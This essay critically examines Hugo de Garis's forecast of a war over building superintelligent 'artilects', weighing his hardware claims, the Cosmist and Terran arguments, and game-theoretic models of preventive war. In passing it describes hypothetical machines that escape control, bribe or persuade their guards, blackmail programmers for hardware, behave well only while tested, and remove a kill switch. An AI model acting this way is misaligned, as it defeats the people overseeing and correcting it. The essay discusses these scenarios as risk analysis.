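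De Garis expected the design of these machines to come from neuroscience, which he thought was backward only because its tools were crude. Nanoscale robots, or "nanots", would explore the brain from inside. He reported that some people expected scanners to pick out individual connections by about 2020, so that engineers could copy an entire brain into a computer and experiment on the copy. Scientists would develop an "intelligence theory" by comparing Einstein's brain with ordinary ones. They could, for example, plot IQ against the number of connections per neuron and extend the line.

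The argument that machines could match human intelligence because brains already produce it is hard to fault. A brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence at that level needs neither asteroid-sized computers nor exotic physics. But the brain's example doesn't show how far machines could surpass us, and extending a line fitted to human IQs by 24 zeros is guesswork. Some superiority seems safe to expect, since a copy of a good mind that ran faster, never tired and shared its work among a thousand duplicates would outdo any single person.

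The dispute between Cosmists and Terrans requires only a machine that could reliably outwit people. Such a machine would frighten the Terrans whether it was ten times more intelligent than humans or 10³⁶ times. The enormous numbers matter more to the Cosmists, who want to build a god.

### One piece of the brain at a time

Many of de Garis's colleagues expected such hardware to bring about intelligence suddenly, at a moment they called the singularity. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam quotes Vinge's 1993 explanation of the mechanism: "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid."

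De Garis thought this would eventually prove true, but he did not expect it "in the next 50 years or so". Machines would first have to reach the human level, and he believed they would get there through the study of the brain. Evolution had built the brain by adding thousands of pieces over time, with no overall plan. Scientists would work out these pieces one by one, and engineers would build each discovery into the next model of artilect, making it a little smarter. Further progress would depend on the next discovery.

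Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, later made a related argument against an early singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. De Garis was counting on the first two, but Allen expected none of the three to succeed by 2045.

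Both men had a point about the difficulty of understanding brains. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not fully explain the worm's behaviour. In 2024 researchers completed the diagram for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, using slices of a dead fly's brain. No scanner can yet pick out every connection in a living human brain.

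De Garis called the period between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the moment when their intelligence shoots up the "climbing time". He thought less than five years would probably be too short for a war, while ten might be enough. His glossary puts the climbing time at ten years or more, probably many more, starting no earlier than about 2030; elsewhere in the manuscript he says decades. He called the slow climb an assumption and admitted that he might be wrong. If only a few pieces of the puzzle turned out to be necessary, artilects could escape human control "in seconds".

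His own hardware figures make a slow climb harder to believe. If the computers of the 2020s were going to have a trillion trillion times the capacity of a brain, only the lack of a design would be holding them back. The first design that matched a person would run at enormous speed as soon as it was switched on. De Garis more or less accepted this, telling one reader that an artilect of human intelligence "becomes a genius an hour later". The gradual rise he predicted therefore covers only the climb to human level, and the war would have to happen during that climb.

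### How capable AI arrived

Capable AI was built from scratch, the approach de Garis had relied on least. A large language model is a network of simulated neurons whose billions of connection weights begin as random numbers. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and backpropagation adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. After training on trillions of words, it can write fluently about most subjects. Further training rewards it for helpful answers and for solving problems. By 2026, such models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

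A person had to specify the target for every module of the CAM-Brain Machine. When a system learns from text, the text already contains the targets, and nobody designs any modules.

The simulated neuron is loosely based on biology, but the engineers had no brain scans and no theory of how people think. They used no nanots, artificial embryos, or quantum computers. Their chips are mostly flat, erase bits at every step, and run so hot that many need liquid cooling. Of the technologies on de Garis's list, only Moore's law played a large part, and components were still far bigger than atoms when it did.

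De Garis was right that computing power would matter a great deal, and AI models improved enormously as companies used more of it for training. One AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and the largest data centres hold several hundred thousand chips, for a total of a few times 10²⁰ operations a second. That exceeds his figure for the brain by a factor of perhaps 10⁵ to 10⁸, far less than the 10²⁴ or more he had expected. The comparison is loose because each arithmetic operation involves many bit flips.

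The sceptics' evidence also became outdated. The roboticist Brooks argued in an essay that having plenty of computing power does not mean we are close to programs that do AI research and improve themselves by rewriting their own code. His evidence was that no program understood a single page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Brooks was right that speed alone would not bring this about, but the speed was already available once engineers had the training method.

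De Garis thought builders would be unable to understand or predict artilects because evolution would have designed them. Large models are instead trained by backpropagation, but his conclusion still holds. Backpropagation also produces billions of numbers that no person chose, and researchers can explain only part of what a model does with them.

His timetable was wrong in both directions. The hardware he expected by 2020 is still billions of times beyond what we can build. He also thought intelligent machines would need at least 50 years of brain science before any real achievement, but they took about half that time and very little brain science. The second error matters more for his forecast of war, which depends on a long rise in machine intelligence. He gave no test for deciding when that rise begins. If the first signs of intelligence were the chatbots of late 2022, his five-year mark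 falls in late 2027, but if they were the networks that learned to recognise photographs in 2012, the rise has already lasted more than ten years.

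## 1997 to 2005: the case for building, the case against, and the third way

After arguing that godlike machines were possible, de Garis reminded his readers that "can does not imply ought". He had named two movements that did not yet exist, and between the *Wired* interviews of 1997 and the book of 2005 he tried to work out what each would say. In the 2001 manuscript he gives six arguments for the Cosmists, starting with the one he found strongest, and five for the Terrans. In the 2008 paper he repeats each argument in a few lines, adds a sixth for the Terrans (they must strike before the machines become too strong to defeat) and gives two for the Cyborgs.

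De Garis admitted that he had picked the labels to favour the Cosmists, whose name suggests a wide view, while "Terran" suggests an inward-looking one. But he also found the Terran case very powerful and said he would try to argue it with equal passion.

### The big picture

The first argument de Garis gave for building artilects was about scale. A person lives about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains, by his count, a trillion trillion stars. On that scale, he argued, human affairs are petty, and people are too short-lived and too stupid to get far from Earth. An artilect could live forever, travel, and spend billions of years finding out how the universe works. By building one, people would take part in something larger than themselves. De Garis guessed that this would appeal mostly to the educated and curious, and expected Cosmists to be more intelligent than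 average.

The argument gives no reason to think that being small makes something unimportant. A toothache hurts just as much in a large universe as in a small one. De Garis was right that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity disappeared, but the same is true of artilects. And if smallness did make people worthless, it would make artilects worthless too, since an artilect of 10⁴⁰ atoms is also tiny in an observable universe of about 10⁸⁰.

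The argument also fits badly with his beliefs about extraterrestrials. He thought it almost certain that countless civilisations had already built artilects and been replaced by them. If so, a ban on Earth would deprive the cosmos of only one of an enormous number of artilect civilisations, which is hard to describe as a cosmic tragedy. He could reply that each one is precious however many there are, but the same reasoning would make every intelligent biological species precious, including ours.

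### A religion for scientists

De Garis dismissed the traditional religions as prescientific superstitions. He still felt the longing behind them, more so as he grew older and lost friends and his second wife. He had read that virtually all of the world's 5,000 to 10,000 cultures had invented gods, so he assumed the longing was nearly universal. Cosmism would satisfy it with a god that was compatible with science and that believers could help to build. He compared the artilect to a pyramid, a mark left by people who know they will die.

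The next argument for building is the appeal of a godlike machine itself. An artilect could experiment on its own matter, use what it learned to redesign itself, turn one chemical element into another, and perhaps create universes and watch them unfold. De Garis expected many Cosmists to find this prospect compelling enough to override everything else.

This is a believable explanation of why some people would build artilects, and de Garis was describing himself. It is much weaker as a justification, because few people think that one person's awe or religious longing entitles them to endanger others. De Garis saw this danger. He cited the Crusades and expected Cosmism to produce fanatics, as other powerful religions had.

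He also predicted that Cosmists would call their opponents "deicidal monsters", meaning killers of gods. The charge makes sense only after an artilect exists, because leaving a machine unbuilt kills nobody, just as a couple who decide against having a child have not killed anyone. One of de Garis's readers suggested putting each machine in front of a mirror and destroying any that recognised itself, and he answered that many Cosmists would consider this murder. They may be right, but that does not help the case for building, because a machine could deserve protection once it existed and still be too dangerous to create. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats the moral status of machines and the safe use of superior intelligence as separate questions.

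### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis liked to explain his Cosmism with a story. An extraterrestrial with godlike technology visits the Earth three billion years ago and finds only bacteria. It alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular creatures, which means there will be no plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy and clearly expects the answer to be yes, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", which those creatures ate in vast numbers. In his analogy, people who ban artilects would be doing what the visitor did. If artilects wiped out billions of people, they might also create their own equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth, which people could no more appreciate than a mouse could study general relativity.

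As the story shows, anyone who is glad that the world contains more than bacteria has to agree that the arrival of new kinds of beings can be good, even when the older kinds could never have understood them. It is much harder to conclude from this that human extinction would be acceptable. As far as anybody knows, bacteria feel nothing and have no plans, so their deaths were no loss to them. Suppose instead that the early Earth had been home to billions of creatures who loved their children, and that Beethoven could exist only if they were all killed. Far fewer people would then call it a tragedy if the visitor stepped in.

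The bacteria also survived. Trillions live in every human body, and larger animals could not digest their food properly without them. So in the history de Garis appeals to, the newcomers and the older inhabitants went on living together.

The cases also differ because the visitor's change lasts forever, while people could later lift a ban on artilects. If they lifted it after a hundred years, they would have lost a hundred years, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

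### What one artilect is worth

In his February 2001 essay, de Garis argued that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so never creating it would be a worse tragedy than losing the human species. He conceded that this sounds monstrous. In the manuscript, the figure is a trillion trillion, which is a trillion times smaller. He does not explain either figure, but both resemble his estimates of how many times faster than a brain an artilect would process bits, so he seems to have used speed as a measure of moral importance.

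Speed cannot be the right measure. In 2008 de Garis thought the best supercomputers were nearly as fast as a human brain, but he did not suggest that switching one off was like killing a person.

The Cosmists could make a better argument. Most people would save a human before a mouse, and would probably explain the choice by what a human can understand, plan and care about. If such abilities make a life matter more, a being with far greater abilities might matter more than a human. One answer is that the abilities count only up to a threshold, and every being above it matters equally. Most people think about one another this way, since hardly anyone believes that a brilliant physicist's life is worth two ordinary ones. A Cosmist can reply that a threshold set exactly at the human level is suspiciously convenient for humans. I know of no fact that would settle this, and de Garis offers none.

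The Cosmists' case also depends on the artilect being conscious, because a machine that felt nothing would gain nothing from existing, however much it knew. Even if it were conscious and blissful, that would not settle whether people should build it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that maximising total happiness would require sacrificing everybody to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to maximising total happiness, but de Garis's more extreme Cosmists would make the sacrifice.

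His exchange rate has strange consequences. If one artilect is worth 10³⁶ people and ten billion people are alive, a Cosmist should accept certain human extinction in return for one chance in 10²⁶ of creating a single artilect. But the same arithmetic is also a reason to wait, because artilects could live for billions of years, and a century is a ten-millionth of one billion years. A consistent Cosmist would wait a century if that made success even slightly more likely, for instance by giving scientists time to find out whether the machines would be conscious.

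### Does evolution create a duty?

De Garis also expected Cosmists to claim that humanity has a duty to serve as a stepping stone to the next stage of evolution. They would argue that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and that if artilects replaced people, that would just be "nature's way".

Natural selection has no aim, however, and people have no duty to further it. It produced the malaria parasite as well as the human brain, and doctors who fight malaria are not neglecting a duty. It isn't a ladder either, since bacteria, supposedly at the bottom, are still thriving. And artilects would not arise by natural selection unless people first chose to build them, so the appeal to nature doesn't settle whether people should.

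De Garis traces both the Cosmists' curiosity and the Terrans' fear to genes that helped our ancestors survive. On his account, evolution can't be a reason to pick either side, because if having evolved made an impulse right, both impulses would be right.

### Predictions that nobody can stop it

The remaining three Cosmist arguments, about human striving, economic momentum and military momentum, are mainly predictions that people will build artilects. De Garis partly recognised this, calling the two momentum arguments "passive" because they would have their effect whether or not any Cosmist argued for them.

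De Garis based his prediction about striving on curiosity. He argued that apes and early humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and were more likely to survive, although he acknowledged that curiosity could be fatal. Their descendants crossed the oceans, climbed Everest and walked on the moon, and he thought they would build artilects for the same reason. He also expected boredom to push people towards building them, because humanity would need a new challenge once a world government had ended wasteful spending on weapons and even the poorest continent had become rich.

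People have also left many things undone, so curiosity alone is evidently not enough to ensure that something gets built or tried. Nobody walked on the moon for at least half a century after 1972. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But neither project had a huge industry or an arms race behind it, and de Garis expected artilects to have both.

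De Garis expected the industry to start with harmless products. Conversational computers, which he called "talkies", would keep lonely people company and come to know their owners as well as a spouse does. Millions of jobs would soon depend on such machines. He doubted that the heads of giant companies would give up their life's work to calm the Terrans, because those he had met at the World Economic Forum in Davos were, he said, "mountains of ego". They would make their products "warm and fuzzy" and avoid talking about how intelligent later models could become. He used the term "creeping Cosmism" for this gradual process, in which nearly every institution would want slightly smarter computers to solve some problem, without anyone deciding to build a god.

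De Garis described how Terran opposition could backfire in the military case. The more the Terrans protested, the more secretive governments would become about weapons research. Alarmed researchers would resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists, and the laboratories might begin to screen applicants for Cosmist opinions. Civilian researchers under pressure from Terrans would move to the weapons laboratories for protection.

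Even if all these predictions are correct, it does not follow that building artilects is a good idea, just as the certainty of future murders is no reason to commit one. But a prediction can affect what it makes sense to do. If a rival is going to build a weapon anyway, a country that abstains may lose an advantage and prevent nothing. That reasoning works only for weapons that obey their owners, and de Garis defines an artilect as beyond human control, so a country that built one first would gain nothing. Rivalry should therefore push both armies to build ever smarter machines that still obey, and a well-informed general would want to stop there. But the general might not know at what point the machines would stop obeying, and creeping Cosmism would take the research past that point through a series of small improvements.

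De Garis did not quite believe that the momentum was unstoppable, since his own forecast includes a global ban.

### What the Terrans fear

The Terrans mainly argue that artilects might exterminate humanity, and that humanity's survival is not negotiable. De Garis compares the Terrans with someone who shoots a burglar to protect the family. Courts generally accept such a defence only when the threat is immediate and nothing milder would stop it. The comparison therefore supports closing a laboratory much better than it supports killing the people who work there.

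The artilects would not have to hate humans to kill them. In a later interview with Bayley, a journalist at Vice, de Garis suggested that they might decide that oxygen was bad for their circuits and get rid of it. He added that he probably killed billions of bacteria with every step he took on a carpet, and did not care. The parable uses bacteria to show how little the older species matters once something greater exists, but here the comparison shows what it would be like for humans to be that older species.

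De Garis called the next Terran argument more irrational. People evolved to fear whatever is suddenly unfamiliar, because it was once likely to be a predator or a snake. A box in the corner that thought almost as well as its owner would cause the same fear. Terrans would say it hardly matters whether the fear is well founded. If several billion people are afraid, their lives are worse, and removing the machines would remove the fear.

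Fear is a real harm, but this argument would justify far too much. De Garis suspected that the same instinct plays a part in racism, and nobody should expel a minority because the majority finds it alarming. Fears of this kind also fade, and elsewhere in the manuscript he remarks that people are "incredibly adaptable" and will get used to living with smart machines. The argument may correctly predict how Terrans would behave, but it doesn't justify their position.

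Unpredictable complexity is a more serious problem. De Garis thought the great strength of his method was that it could produce circuits too complicated for any engineer to design or understand, which he called "complexity independence". The Terrans would object that nobody could work out from such a circuit how the machine would treat people. The Cosmists would propose testing the machines in the factory before selling them. The Terrans would answer that testing itself is dangerous, because a machine near the human level might suddenly far surpass it while being tested.

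People do predict the behaviour of things whose workings they don't understand. Dog breeders have never known how a retriever's brain works, but by choosing which dogs to breed they produced an animal that is usually gentle with children. The method works because the breeder is cleverer than the dog. A machine cleverer than its testers could realise that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. So the Terran argument is weak against the early household robots, as de Garis agreed, and gets stronger as machines approach and then exceed their makers' intelligence.

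### A risk nobody can calculate

De Garis imagined the Cosmists discussing how small a risk of extinction would be acceptable. The Terrans would be horrified by the question, and would also ask how anyone could calculate the risk. They conclude that people should not take a risk that nobody can calculate, because it could be large. De Garis summarized their view in a reply to a reader, writing that the chance of extermination may be remote, but the stakes are so high that only zero risk is acceptable.

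The zero-risk policy cannot work as a general rule, because nobody can calculate the risks of a worldwide ban on artilects either, so the policy would forbid the ban too. De Garis thought that enforcing a ban might require something like a police state, with officials spying on researchers in their homes. If his forecast is right, and the attempt to reduce the risk to zero ends in a war that kills billions, the zero-risk policy is one of the most dangerous anyone has proposed.

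The Cosmists can add that refusing to build artilects would do harm even if it went smoothly. De Garis suggested that a captive artilect might bribe its guards with a cure for cancer, an economy without major slumps or a complete theory of physics. A ban would mean giving these up, or at least waiting longer for them. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a much greater intellect might know how to cure.

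The Terrans do not need such an extreme rule, however. They can admit that they don't know the risk and still give a rough range for it, say between one in a thousand and one in two. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would then be between eight million and four billion, not counting everyone who would have been born later. A person who considers even the low end too high does not need to know where in the range the true figure lies. To answer this argument, the Cosmists would have to show that the risk is far below one in a thousand or that the benefits are enormous. Because evolved machines are unpredictable, it is very hard to show that the risk is that low.

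Irreversibility also favours the Terrans, but only in part. If people can learn more about a risk by waiting, and would lose much less by waiting than by making a mistake, they should wait. This is a reason not to build artilects yet, but it holds only until researchers have learned what they need to know, so it cannot support the Terran demand that artilects should never exist.

The size of the risk matters only to people whose views fall between the extreme forms of the two positions. A Terran who demands zero risk will not be moved by evidence that the risk has fallen from one in ten to one in a million, nor will a Cosmist who thinks an artilect is worth 10³⁶ people be moved by evidence that the risk has risen from one in a million to one in ten.

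### People who never agreed

De Garis saved the angriest Terran argument for last and wrote it as a speech. The Terrans accuse the Cosmists of supreme arrogance for running an experiment that could kill everybody, including the billions who want no part in it, and moving the experiment to a distant planet does not satisfy them.

This argument depends less on forecasts than any other on either side. It holds even if the risk is small, as long as the people who would bear it have not accepted it. The Cosmists could point out that people constantly impose risks on one another, as drivers do when they endanger pedestrians without asking them. But the danger from one driver is small, most people benefit from roads, courts can order compensation, and voters can change the traffic laws. If an artilect destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to compensate or to vote.

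A referendum would be much better than a secret laboratory, but it would not fully provide the missing consent. The losing side would still face extinction because of other people's votes, and children and future generations would have no say. The Terrans have a similar problem, because their ban would bind Cosmists who had not agreed to it and might deny sick people a cure. Still, denying someone a possible benefit is usually less serious than exposing them to possible death.

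De Garis accepted much of this. He said a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. He said he was campaigning publicly because humanity should have the chance to stop people like him.

### Becoming the artilect

The Cyborgs hope to avoid the choice between people and artilects by turning people into artilects. In the 2008 paper, de Garis writes that they want to experience godhood themselves instead of watching a machine enjoy it, and that some of them believe there would be no Terrans left to fight if everybody converted.

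Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, was a well-known champion of the idea at the time. Salon (1999) reported that he was planning to wire his brain directly to his computer, and that he thought becoming cyborgs might save the human race if machines threatened to take over. Others have since made similar proposals. According to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a "crash program" in brain technologies to make people smarter. Elon Musk announced the implant company Neuralink in 2017, and Griffith Review quotes him as saying in 2018 that in the best case humans "effectively merge with AI".

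De Garis was himself attracted to the idea of enhancing his own mind. He imagined raising his intelligence by 10% to appreciate string theory with less effort, then by another 10%, and asked why he should stop before he became a god. But he suspected that the god would no longer be him, because his old self would be lost among 10⁴⁰ new components. He reasoned that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

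To support this, he calculated that a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry, at the switching speed he assumed for his hand-held artilect, would process about 10²³ times as many bits a second as the brain. That implant would fit in the skull with almost no expansion. One of a few cubic millimetres, which a doctor could inject, would still process about 10²⁰ times as many. In either case, the human part would contribute almost nothing, and the Terrans would see an "artilect in human disguise".

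De Garis gave the example of a young mother who has a piece of such material, no bigger than a grain of sugar, added to her newborn's brain. The baby looks the same, but only about a trillionth of its mental capacity is now used for human thought. De Garis wrote that she has, in effect, killed her child.

The calculation has the same overheating problem as his hand-held artilect, but the conclusion holds even for a much weaker implant. An implant that gave off one watt and erased bits as efficiently as physics allows could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits a second, still some 30,000 times his figure for the whole brain.

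A small share of the processing may not mean a small share of the person. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons and mainly coordinates movement. People with a damaged cerebellum may walk and speak unsteadily, but their families still recognise them as the same people. If an implant did enormous calculations to serve wishes that came from the human part, the result might be a person with an extraordinarily good tool. De Garis assumed instead that the implant would have its own aims and soon want to shed the body.

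No one would have to install the whole factor of 10²³ at once, either. If implants doubled a person's total capacity every year, reaching it would take about 76 years. The human and artificial parts would be equal after the first year, and at every step the person could stop or complain that something felt wrong. De Garis conceded to one reader that the two parts might contribute comparably in the early stages. A LessWrong post, *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, defends gradual conversion on similar grounds. Copying a brain into a computer would create a second person and let the first one die, but an implant that slowly took over would preserve a single continuous mind.

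This is a good answer to the charge that the mother has killed her child, but a weaker one to the Terrans, who care more about what the cyborg might do to them than about whether it is still the same person. A slow human part would also hold back a fast artificial one, so cyborgs who left more decisions to their implants would outperform those who thought everything over. Human wishes might gradually lose their influence through a series of voluntary choices. The cyborg would at least start out with human attachments, which an artilect evolved in a laboratory might never have.

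De Garis also had an objection that did not depend on the calculation. Conversion would prevent a conflict only if everyone converted at the same rate, which he considered totally unrealistic. Rich countries could afford it sooner than poor ones. Many people would refuse, and he thought most mothers would be repelled by the idea of modifying their babies. He was still making this point years later, and Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* summarises his prediction that a sizable proportion of humanity will not accept "being cyborged". A mixed population would be worse than one with no cyborgs, because Terrans could not tell from a distance who was a cyborg.

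Revulsion may be a poor guide to what people will eventually accept. The first birth from in vitro fertilisation appalled many people in 1978, but the technique has since produced more than ten million children. De Garis expected millions of people, perhaps billions, to experiment with becoming cyborgs as they saw their friends benefit, and he found the possibility of everyone converting "harder to judge" than his other peaceful scenarios. Uneven progress remains a problem even if the revulsion fades. If capacity doubled every year, someone who started 20 years late would face people with a million times their capacity.

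### More than two choices

"We either build them or we don't," de Garis told Bayley, and he called the decision binary. That is true of any particular machine, but many different policies could count as building or not building.

Even his Terrans would permit machines below a certain level of intelligence, so much of the quarrel would be about where to draw the line. That is difficult without a scale of machine intelligence, and creeping Cosmism would keep pushing the line upwards. Governments could instead limit what a machine can do. One reader told de Garis that a machine cannot fire missiles unless somebody connects it to them. He replied that a smart enough machine could bribe or persuade people to give it access, and that a machine with hardly any access to the world would be useless. The risk of bribery and persuasion is serious, but he was wrong about usefulness, because a machine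 that only proved theorems would be very useful without seeing or hearing anything.

Other readers proposed a switch or a bomb that would destroy a disobedient machine. De Garis accepted that this might work for an isolated artilect. It would not work for a network the economy depended on, since destroying the network could leave millions of people unemployed and starving. The machine would also have a strong motive to get rid of the bomb. These are good reasons not to rely on a switch against a machine far superior to people, but they are weaker for a machine near the human level. The switch would be more useful combined with a limit on intelligence.

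Delay is another option, and de Garis in effect recommended it himself, since he wanted useful robots first and a decision on artilects later. Although he might say that this only postpones a yes or no, people who decide not to build artilects can reconsider every year, which they may not be able to do after deciding to build them.

Some of his contemporaries thought the important choice was what kind of machine to build. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, pointed out that people must accept the competitive motives evolution gave them but can design the motives of their machines. He called for a broad political movement to regulate those motives. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, wrote about creating "volition-respecting AI", which respects what others want. A special report published by the Lifeboat Foundation described an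 AI without a conscience as a "superhuman psychopath". It said that prudence would forbid building one, but that somebody would almost certainly do so anyway, probably within two decades, because most researchers were leaving moral questions until they had got the intelligence to work.

De Garis did not believe that anyone could guarantee a machine's good behaviour through repeated redesign. He therefore counted building a machine designed to be safe as building an artilect, because it might still kill everyone. This left a binary choice between building and not building. Careful design does not change that choice for someone who accepts no risk at all, or for someone who thinks the artilect is worth any risk. For someone who thinks that a risk of one in a million differs from a risk of one in two, how people build the machine may matter more than whether they build it.

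De Garis wrote that he had painted the division between Cosmists and Terrans in "very stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect", and that most people would probably hold some mixture of the two views. People with mixed views can accept a limit, a delay or a safer design, so his forecast of war requires all of these compromises to fail.

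## How the war was supposed to begin, and how many it would kill

De Garis told at least three stories about how compromise would fail. In his 1997 interview with *Wired*, the Terrans dominate the Earth, the Cosmists flee to colonies in space, and the Terrans threaten to bomb them there. In the 2001 manuscript, an accident with smart machines leads to a ban, and the Cosmists go underground and then leave secretly for an asteroid. The 2008 paper drops the ban and the asteroid, and has the Terrans seize a world government and start killing Cosmists, who fight back.

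The details of the outbreak determine who has a reason to attack and whether anything could stop them. In the manuscript, though, de Garis wrote that these details didn't matter much to him, since any major war with late-century weapons would kill billions.

### An accident, a ban and an asteroid

In the 2001 version, researchers worry first, because their laboratories are a decade or more ahead of anything the public has seen. Then owners of talking household machines begin to ask how smart the companies will let the machines get. Terran groups sabotage factories and kill a few executives, and leading researchers get bodyguards. Most people still tolerate the machines, as long as the machines hurt nobody.

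De Garis predicted that an intelligent machine would eventually cause serious harm. He doubted that the trouble would start in the home, because companies would test household robots thoroughly and build them too weak to injure anyone, though even a weak robot could poison its owner's drink. He also imagined soldier robots getting out of control, a stock market shock that puts millions out of work, and a network of machines that blackmails its programmers for better hardware. Worse incidents would bring stronger demands for a ban, and the United Nations would eventually attempt one.

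In the course of events de Garis thought most probable, some countries resist the ban. His example was Japan, which would lose sales and perhaps much of its standard of living if it obeyed while Korea or China did not. Committed Cosmists move to such countries, or to poor ones with lax policing, and the Terran countries respond with spies and embargoes. The holdouts then suffer accidents of their own, and eventually every government adopts the ban.

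He said that everything after that point was speculation and invited readers to improve on it. Writing as a Cosmist leader, he considered founding a Cosmist state on Earth, as the Zionists had founded Israel, but decided that the Terran nations could destroy it in a first strike. He ruled out other stars as too far away and settled on a colony in the asteroid belt, where several hundred people would pose as miners. They might also pose as a religious order, which would explain why none of them went home. The organisers would secretly give recruits truth drugs to check their loyalty.

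The colony would need weapons small enough to hide, such as a plague of molecular machines that destroys human brains, or self-copying ones that eat all the plants. It would reveal them only if the Terrans discovered its purpose and threatened to attack. De Garis compared the resulting standoff to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. If war came and the Cosmists won, they might kill the survivors on Earth or get on with building artilects. If the Terrans won, they would suppress the research more brutally than before, and a few decades later another secret society would try again. He expected this cycle to continue until the Cosmists won.

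The first half of this story is more believable than the second, and it ends in a worldwide ban rather than a war. The billions of deaths come from the second half, in which a few hundred people own a weapon that can wipe out a planet. If such a small group could make one, so could a doomsday cult with no interest in artilects, and the world would face gigadeath even if nobody wanted to build them.

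### The coup of 2008

The later version is shorter and more violent. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. As robots approach human intelligence, alarm turns to panic, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans then take over the global government that de Garis expected by mid-century and begin a worldwide purge, planning to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have anticipated the purge and have their own weapons and forces.

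It is odd that the Terrans need a coup, because in 2001 de Garis expected most people to side with them once they were frightened enough, and a majority can vote for a ban. A coup makes more sense if the public is evenly divided, and by 2008 he was stressing how evenly his lecture audiences split. A large Terran majority would make the Cosmists fugitives, while an even split could lead to something like a civil war.

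### The Terrans' deadline

The 2008 paper also contains the argument that is supposed to make war nearly unavoidable. With the steps de Garis left implicit filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Once artilects exist, they will easily defeat people in any war.
2. The Terrans can therefore win only before artilects exist.
3. Nobody knows exactly when that will be, so the Terrans must strike early.
4. The Cosmists follow the Terrans' debates, expect the strike and arm themselves.
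5. An armed enemy will be harder to defeat later, so the Terrans have more reason to strike soon.
6. The Terrans' preparations give the Cosmists more reason to arm, to hurry the artilect along, or to strike first themselves.

The first three steps give the Terrans what political scientists would call a preventive motive for war, which is to attack now because the enemy will be stronger in a few years. The arming that follows gives both sides a pre-emptive motive, since whoever moves first has the advantage.

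In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why such motives should ever lead to fighting. Because war is destructive, both sides ought to prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. He found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

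Fearon illustrated the pre-emptive case with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose the Terrans would win 90% of the time if they attacked first but only 40% if the Cosmists did. In Fearon's model, peace can then hold only if the two sides' combined losses from the fighting itself would exceed half the value of what is at stake, since 90% minus 40% is 50%.

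He doubted that leaders often face such a pure case. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought first-strike advantages mostly make other quarrels harder to settle.

### How large a shift, and how fast

Fearon considered the preventive motive more common and more important. In his model, side A is getting stronger. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period on. Side B can accept A's demands or fight, and fighting costs it c. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much both sides value the next period compared with this one. B does better to attack at once if

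δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

A would like to placate B by promising to stay moderate, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is stronger.

If A's chance of winning will rise only a little, from 40% to 42%, and δ is 0.95, the left side is slightly negative, so B has no reason to attack even if fighting would do no damage.

The artilect is the opposite extreme, because it would make a Cosmist victory nearly certain. Fearon's formula doesn't quite fit, because it assumes that A still has to leave B something, but the calculation is simple. If control of the Earth is worth 1 unit a year and δ is 0.95, control from now on is worth 20 units. If the Terrans would have an 80% chance of winning today, fighting is worth 16 units to them, minus their losses from the fighting. If they wait, the most the Cosmists can offer is full control this year, worth 1 unit, because no promise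 about later years can bind them. The Terrans should therefore attack unless their losses from the fighting would exceed 15 units, three quarters of the value of permanent control.

If the Terrans are sure that artilects will be hostile, the theory supports de Garis's forecast. It can also fit his timetable. Preventive war requires a large and rapid shift in power. His forecast needed machine intelligence to climb slowly to human level, but he expected an explosion after that. The war would have to begin just before the explosion.

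That moment may be hard to recognise. Powell (2006) found that one mechanism underlies preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that bring future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Fearon's example of such a dispute is Finland's refusal in 1939 to give Stalin a few tiny islands. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what he might demand once he had them. Each small increase in the legal limit on machine intelligence would be a similar concession. The Terrans might resist a trivial increase because of what it would make possible, or they might accept every increase and later find that they had missed their chance.

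### What the Terrans expect the war to cost

De Garis wrote that the Terrans would rather kill "a few million Cosmists" than risk billions of human lives. Five million people would be about 0.06% of a population of eight billion. Counting only people alive at the time, killing that many would save lives on average if the risk of extermination were above that percentage and the killing were certain to remove it.

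If a gigadeath war killed three billion people, the risk of extermination would have to exceed 37.5% for the war to save lives, again supposing that it ended the danger for good. In 2001 de Garis didn't think it would. He expected new Cosmists to keep trying until they won, so a Terran victory would bring only a few decades of safety. A Terran who also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept the war at a much lower risk of extermination, but would still want to know how long a victory was likely to last.

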